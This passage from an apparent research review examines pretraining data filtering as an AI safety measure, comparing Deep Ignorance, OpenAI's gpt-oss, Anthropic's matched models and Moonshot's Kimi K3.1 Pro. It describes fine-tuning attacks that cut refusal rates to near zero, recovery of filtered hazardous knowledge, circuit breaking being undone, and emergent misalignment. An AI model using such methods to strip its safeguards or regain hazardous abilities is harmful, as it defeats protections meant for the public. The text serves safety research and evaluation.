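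Adding aligned examples had a much larger effect than filtering, and this effect extended to the textbook scenarios. Models given aligned examples and models given misaligned examples received about the same amount of artificial text about similar situations, so the difference between them should come mainly from what the AI in the text chose to do. Stories about good AI characters worked much less well, perhaps because they rarely covered the situations in the test.

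When the training data included aligned examples, filtering out bad ones made little difference after post-training. This counts against the idea that removing bad examples makes safety training less effective. But in many of the aligned documents, the AI considers the harmful action before rejecting it, so even the filtered model had learned about bad behaviour. Like Maini and colleagues' rewritten documents, these examples may give a model the understanding it would otherwise get from raw harmful text.

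The results for misaligned examples are harder to explain. The model that received them throughout pretraining became less misaligned than the baseline after post-training, much as Li and colleagues would predict. The model that received them only in midtraining stayed more misaligned than the baseline. Tice and colleagues trained one model per setting, so they can't tell how much of the difference is due to timing rather than chance variation between runs.

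The benefits of aligned examples survived ordinary post-training and, according to the paper, later fine-tuning on harmless data. But the examples did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of unsafe examples makes a model misbehave more broadly. There is therefore little reason to expect the benefits to withstand an attacker. The post-trained model with aligned examples throughout averaged 45% on seven ability tests, compared with 49% for the baseline. The main test measures which of two actions a model picks, not what it would do if it could use tools and work towards a goal.

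### Practical skills

Skills such as finding flaws in software fall between facts and propensities. They depend on specialised knowledge, which a filter can remove, but also on general abilities that a developer wants to keep. If O'Brien and colleagues' explanation is right, the more of a skill a model can learn from harmless text, the less filtering should protect against it.

Maiwald and colleagues' protein models provide some evidence for this, since further training on non-viral proteins alone restored part of a filtered model's ability to predict viral mutations.

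The evidence for cybersecurity is less direct. Roland and colleagues filtered out cybersecurity text, but they measured how well their models predicted such text, not whether the models could find a flaw in a program. Researchers could test that skill by training a filtered model and its baseline further on ordinary programming, then giving both the same security tasks. If the further training narrowed the gap between the two models, a company could restore part of the filtered skill just by adapting the model to its own code.

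## Developers' filtered models and the case for public release

Some companies now filter the training data of the models they offer to users, and a few have published results. Outsiders can check little of this work because they may lack an unfiltered model to compare with the filtered one, or the test used to produce a published score.

### OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI says it filtered their pretraining text for harmful content, particularly hazardous biosecurity knowledge, by reusing filters it built for an earlier model, GPT-4o. O'Brien and colleagues list gpt-oss among the models whose developers report filtering without describing it.

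Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), who work at OpenAI, report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the company also cut several biology-related datasets to about half their size. To see whether this made a difference, they compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model whose training data was not cut this way.

The models gpt-oss and o4-mini do about equally well on general tests of science and mathematics, so if filtering its training data had made gpt-oss worse at biology, o4-mini should have been better at it. Wallace and colleagues trained both models to stop refusing, because refusals would have distorted the scores, and found that gpt-oss was about as good at biology as its general ability would suggest. They conclude that filtering brought no easy gains in safety.

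But this comparison tests the halving and reveals little about the filters. After halving, a fact that appeared in 200 documents still appears in about 100, which may be enough for a large model to learn it. O'Brien and colleagues, in contrast, designed their filters to catch every document on the subject. OpenAI may have used the GPT-4o filters on o4-mini's data too, in which case both models lack the same documents and comparing them can't show what the filters achieved. The models may also differ in size, data and later training, and any of these differences could hide an effect.

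Wallace and colleagues also suggest that an attacker may not get quick gains by training gpt-oss on more biology text. Slow gains would not make gpt-oss resemble the Deep Ignorance models, which improved slowly under such training because they had so much to learn. Instead, gpt-oss may already know most of what the text could teach it. Testing an unfiltered version of gpt-oss would show which explanation is right.

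### Fine-tuning gpt-oss for the worst case

The main experiment in the OpenAI study was an attack that Wallace and colleagues call malicious fine-tuning. They assumed a skilled attacker who had good data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars but could not train a comparable model from scratch. For comparison, one run of the main attack on the Deep Ignorance models cost an estimated $40 to $170 in computing time.

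They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. One round of training cut the refusal rate for unsafe requests to nearly 0%. Other rounds aimed to make the model as capable as possible in cybersecurity and in biology, where it had access to a web browser.

The fine-tuned model scored one point above o3, a closed OpenAI model, on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and below it on the other three. It averaged about the same as o3 on four further tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit. It still did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

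OpenAI had already rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model would meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity.

The margin may have been small. METR (2025), a research organisation that reviewed OpenAI's methods, notes that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of the four biology evaluations. OpenAI said it had adopted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations. Such a review gives outsiders some influence over a test without giving them the dangerous model. OpenAI did not release its fine-tuned versions.

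The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable open-weight model in the biology tests. But Wallace and colleagues didn't give the other open models the same fine-tuning or tools, so its real lead was probably smaller.

A model's ability after a strong attack matters more in deciding whether to publish it than the effect of any one safeguard, and the study measures that ability well. It can't show how well the filters worked, because it provides a score after an attack (*F* in the earlier notation) but no baseline score (*U*). A score near o3's could mean that the attack restored what the filters had removed, or that the filters had removed little.

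OpenAI later released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of gpt-oss models fine-tuned to classify content. It applied the earlier worst-case findings to them because it had fine-tuned them without additional biological or cybersecurity data. This inference is reasonable given how strong the earlier attack was. But fine-tuning can affect a model's ability in a dangerous subject even when the data leaves that subject out. Maiwald and colleagues' protein models, for example, regained some ability on viral proteins from non-viral data.

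### Anthropic's matched models

Anthropic made the comparison that OpenAI's study lacks. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and one on data filtered to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They drew the filtered dataset from a larger pool, so they could give both models the same number of examples without repeating text as O'Brien and colleagues had to.

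At what they call a medium model size, the unfiltered model answered 33.7% of WMDP questions correctly and the filtered one 30.8%, where guessing gives 25%. As a share of the score above chance, the loss is

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7, or about 33%.

The main Deep Ignorance model's scores on the original multiple-choice WMDP-Bio imply a loss of about 42%. This agrees fairly well with Anthropic's result, given that the two experiments used different filters and data and that Anthropic's test was not limited to biology.

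Anthropic's 33% figure is less precise than it looks, because even the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance. Chen and colleagues give an uncertainty of ±0.4 points for each score. If these are standard errors, the 33% has a standard error of five or six percentage points. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, so answer length and subject knowledge apparently both contributed little to the models' scores.

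They also tried several thresholds for removing documents and highlighted one at which scores for general knowledge, code, prose, and ordinary chemistry and biology did not fall significantly. Mathematics scores were noisier across thresholds. Choosing a threshold after seeing the scores can make a filter look slightly better than it is.

The experiment also shows why a classifier's accuracy is poor evidence that a filter works. Chen and colleagues tested classifiers on harmful and harmless documents written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sonnet did best when instructed to flag the harmful ones, with an F1 score of 0.96, while a much smaller fine-tuned classifier scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole dataset, so they tried it as a second stage after the small classifier. Filtering with the small classifier alone lowered the trained model's score on harmful questions, but with Sonnet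 added, the model scored slightly higher than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that the artificial documents were too unlike real pretraining text.

Chen and colleagues did not test fine-tuning, which they list as future work. Anthropic keeps its models' weights private, so nobody else can run that test on these models. The experiment supports the claim that filtering reduces what a model learns, but it provides no evidence about tamper resistance.

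### Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Beijing company Moonshot AI removed cybersecurity data while developing Kimi K3.1 Pro and tried to keep the model's general coding skills, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. In October 2026, Moonshot reported that the model scored 81.0% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. Nobody outside the company had verified the results. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 4 November.

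The filtered model failed 19.0% of tasks, twice the other version's 9.5%, but it still completed about nine-tenths as many. It also did better than its predecessor. ABC Color's *La china Moonshot dice que ha limitado capacidades de ciberataque* (2026) reports that Moonshot acknowledges the model can still identify security flaws, though the company claims it does so less well than other advanced models.

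The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot filtered the midtraining data and the reinforcement-learning tasks. If Moonshot left the main pretraining data alone, the model may have learned much of the subject before the filtering began. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, starting a filter 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective. The 9.5-point difference also reflects both changes, so it doesn't show how much came from removing text and how much from removing tasks.

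Once the weights are public, outsiders can fine-tune the model and measure how much better it gets at hacking. They can't measure the recovery cost without Moonshot's test and the version that scored 90.5%, and publishing that version would defeat the purpose of the measures. Government testers can do some of this evaluation. For example, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the British and American AI institutes' joint tests of the predecessor's hacking abilities. Such tests measure what a model can do, but not what it could have done without filtering.

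| Filtered model | Developer's comparison | Published fine-tuning attack by the developer | Weights open to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | o4-mini, a different model | Yes | Filtered model only |
| Anthropic's test models | Matched unfiltered model | No | Neither model |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Similar version without the measures | None reported | Filtered model only, as planned |
| Deep Ignorance | Matched unfiltered model | Yes | Both models |

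### What the Deep Ignorance release contains

The 18 released models consist of:

- four that have finished pretraining but not annealing, one unfiltered and three filtered;
- six that have finished both stages, namely the baseline and five filtered models;
- six with circuit breaking, half of which also had latent adversarial training;
- two that trained on false documents.

There are at least 470 checkpoints from the pretraining and annealing runs. If they are evenly spaced, they are about 5 billion tokens apart. EleutherAI was also uploading the original training files, including the optimiser state needed to resume a run exactly where it stopped.

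O'Brien and colleagues' published collection also includes the random starting checkpoint and the unfiltered documents, 410 million for pretraining and 89 million for annealing. It contains the Robust and cloze versions of WMDP-Bio and the practice questions they used to check the models' familiarity with test formats. The project's code is also public.

The release does not include the filtered datasets. This is a sensible precaution, since anyone with both the filtered and unfiltered versions could compare them to find the removed documents. The protection is limited, because the unfiltered data still contains those documents and a person with a suitable keyword list could look for them. The omission also makes the filtered models harder to reproduce. Other researchers can retrain the baseline on the same documents, but they can only approximate the data behind the filtered models.

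### What other researchers can do with the weights

Sharing the models lets other researchers test them without repeating the pretraining. Training one matched pair took about 31,000 GPU-hours, whereas one fine-tuning attack takes roughly 9 to 34. A university group that downloads the pair can therefore run its own attack with about a thousandth or less of the computing power it would need if it also had to train the pair.

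The weights also let others check published results. For example, anyone can find out which of the paper's two LAMBADA scores for the baseline is right, or repeat the fine-tuning attack and publish exact scores where the paper shows only curves. Outsiders cannot check the comparisons by OpenAI, Anthropic or Moonshot in this way.

Independent attacks are probably the most valuable use, because each stronger attack raises the lower bound on what an attacker could recover. EleutherAI asks other researchers to look for cases where filtering resists tampering less than its own experiments suggest, especially since the field has no standard test of tamper resistance.

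The filtered models can also serve as a reference for unlearning, since researchers rarely have a model that never learned the subject to compare with. O'Brien and colleagues recommend comparing unlearning methods with filtering. A researcher could apply a method to the baseline, fine-tune the result and the filtered model on the same text about the target, and compare their recovery costs:

- if the unlearned model recovers much faster, it probably still contains much of the knowledge;
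- if both take about equally long, the method has passed a demanding test, though another attack might still separate them;
- if the unlearned model takes longer, it may have lost more, or the method may have made the subject harder to learn, as DETER perhaps does.

The filtered model is an imperfect reference because most of the documents removed from its training data were probably harmless. An unlearning method that removed only the target knowledge and left ordinary virology intact would look incomplete by comparison. The extra-weak filter removed far fewer documents, so the model trained with it may be a useful second reference, although it retains more of the target knowledge.

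Lastly, the models let researchers study how missing knowledge differs from suppressed knowledge inside a network. One approach is model diffing, which compares two models' internal features to find those that only one has. The circuit-broken baseline and the filtered model both perform poorly on the target questions, so any reliable internal difference between them could help identify suppression in other models. The checkpoints would also show when the two models began to diverge.

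### Who has used the models

Wallace and colleagues cite the Deep Ignorance paper to support the point that attackers can fine-tune open models, and Chen and colleagues cite its results on fine-tuning. Each group worked with its own company's models rather than those from the paper.

At least two of the papers already discussed used the released weights. *Bergson* used the strongly filtered model, and Tice and colleagues built their baseline from the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues still had to pretrain their own filtered models, but they avoided pretraining a baseline, which is the saving we would expect from the argument about shared costs. Neither study was designed to repeat the original attacks or find a stronger one.

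Downloads are weaker evidence of use, because automated scripts can account for many of them and one person can download a model repeatedly. At one point, the collection page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face showed 407 downloads for the baseline and 94 for the main filtered model. Anyone comparing the two models needs both, so many of the baseline downloads were probably for some other purpose.

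Despite its similar name, *The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, 2026) did not use the suite, although it could have. The paper proposes a way to tell from a model's activations whether the model knows a subject. The method takes a question about, say, Harry Potter and a version that replaces the identifying name, then subtracts the activations for the second from those for the first. The difference should mostly reflect what the model associates with the name. Across many questions, these differences should point in similar directions if the model knows the subject and scatter if it doesn't.

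One of their measures averages these differences within batches of questions, scales each average to length 1, and takes the mean squared distance between them. If *c* is the mean cosine of the angles between the averages, this distance is

*D*² = 2 − 2*c*,

so it is 0 when all the averages point the same way and 2 when they are perpendicular on average. For ten models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, *D*² was about 1.2 higher for invented authors, whom the models could not know, than for Harry Potter. The mean cosine was therefore about 0.6 lower.

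Peleg and colleagues write that the ideal test would use a model trained from scratch without the subject, but they call this "prohibitively expensive and inaccessible". They do not cite the Deep Ignorance models, which come close to what they describe. Because they used invented authors instead, their known and unknown questions also differ in content. Harry Potter is famous and has a distinctive vocabulary, so some of the difference in the measure may come from the questions rather than the models' knowledge.

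With the Deep Ignorance models, researchers could ask the same questions of a model that learned the subject and one that mostly didn't. They should also include the circuit-broken baseline, because its scrambled activations might lead the measure to classify suppressed knowledge as ignorance. Peleg and colleagues tested models after unlearning and found that more scattered activations were correlated with less recovery through examples in the prompt (−0.51). A related measure of scatter was positively correlated with recovery through attacks on the activations (+0.48). A single score may therefore poorly predict how well a model would resist attack.

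Their method would need some adaptation, since it replaces names and they tested it on instruction-tuned models. The filtered models' training data also probably still contained some documents about the target. But the cost of pretraining is no longer a reason to skip the test.

### Whether such weak models can represent current ones

One objection to relying on these models is that they are too weak and narrow. Kimi K3.1 Pro belongs to a class of models with about three trillion parameters, more than 400 times as many as a Deep Ignorance model. Its context window is almost 500 times as long. The Deep Ignorance models cover one subject and cannot follow instructions or search the web.

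A small model can still be good enough to compare two safeguards under the same attack, since both start from the same network. If fine-tuning on Wikipedia undoes circuit breaking at this size, developers of larger models have good reason to check for the same problem.

The objection is much stronger for abilities the small models lack. A more capable model might infer the removed facts from the science left in its training data. It might also do far more with documents it finds itself. Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss a browser because earlier OpenAI work had found that browsing substantially improved results on biology risk tests. The Deep Ignorance models needed someone to put the right abstract in the prompt, but a model that can search, read and plan over many hours may find that abstract without help and then do much of the work that follows.

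Reading a paper is a small part of a technical project, and a capable assistant can help with the rest. This weakens the argument that supplying text to a model adds little risk because a person could read it directly. Measuring the effect of that help would require larger filtered models with instruction tuning and tools.

### Filtering as a tool for censorship

Data filtering could also remove political facts. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI safety methods serve the aims of whoever uses them, including censorship. Of the three types of control they compare, filtering pretraining data changes a model most deeply. A system prompt, which is a standing instruction to the model, is easy to alter, and further training can reverse much of post-training. But a model can't report an event that was missing from its training data unless someone supplies the information later.

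Ball and Hackemann cite a 2024 Financial Times article on Chinese AI companies that remove "problematic" text and compile keywords for politically sensitive material. Censorship can also affect models whose developers never intended to censor anything. They point to studies in which Western models gave censored answers when prompted in Simplified Chinese, because the public text available for training already reflected government control.

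Better tamper resistance makes this problem worse. Ball and Hackemann describe the view that jailbreaks, which get around a model's refusals, are a kind of "freedom insurance" for people under restrictive governments. A jailbreak can't extract a fact the model never learned, but fine-tuning can teach it, and should be easiest when the missing text is widely available. Accounts of a censored historical event are usually available abroad, but the people the censor targets may not be able to get them.

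Releasing the Deep Ignorance models probably doesn't help censors much. Keyword filtering of this kind was already in use when the models came out, and Ball and Hackemann note that only organisations with substantial computing power and expertise can filter data and retrain a model. The published research may help such organisations more than the weights do, since it shows that filtering can require little compute compared with training and be hard to reverse.

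The weights could also help people detect censorship. Ball and Hackemann, who do not want alignment research to stop, call for transparency, competition between models, public education, and standard tests that reveal which information a model suppresses, even when its developer won't cooperate. Researchers could check such a test on a filtered model and its unfiltered baseline, because they know which subject the filtered model lacks. If the test misses such a large gap in biology knowledge, it is unlikely to detect a few missing political events.

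### What a release reveals to attackers

A public release might help attackers by showing them which attacks work and how much fine-tuning they need. The added risk is small for this suite because the target is proxy knowledge and stronger open models already have more of it.

This defence would fail for real weapons knowledge, as it would for the unrestricted version of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Developers in that position can share less. Wallace and colleagues published only a general description of their attack, judging that the value of openness outweighed the risk of informing attackers. Giving a few trusted testers controlled access to the matched pair would allow independent attacks without a public release, but only testers chosen by the developer could then look for stronger attacks.

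### Credit for weak filters

A successful experiment on small models may also lend credibility to much less effective filters. "We filtered the data" can mean removing almost every document on a subject, halving a few datasets, or filtering only the data used in the last stages of training. News reports that Moonshot had curbed its model's hacking ability were accurate, but a reader could easily miss that the model still passed 81% of the company's exploitation tests.

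Withholding the research models would not prevent such claims, since OpenAI was already filtering data before the Deep Ignorance release. Publishing the models at least gives critics specific results to ask for: how much text the filter removed, how an unfiltered version scores, and how much fine-tuning the filtered model needs to match that score.

A developer could provide some of this without publishing a dangerous baseline. It could train two small models that differ only in whether their data was filtered, and release the results but not the models. If each model had 1 billion parameters and was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the pair would take about 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations, or roughly 1% of the computation for one Deep Ignorance model. The results might not hold for the developer's main model, but if the filter had no effect on the small pair, the developer would need other evidence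 that it works.
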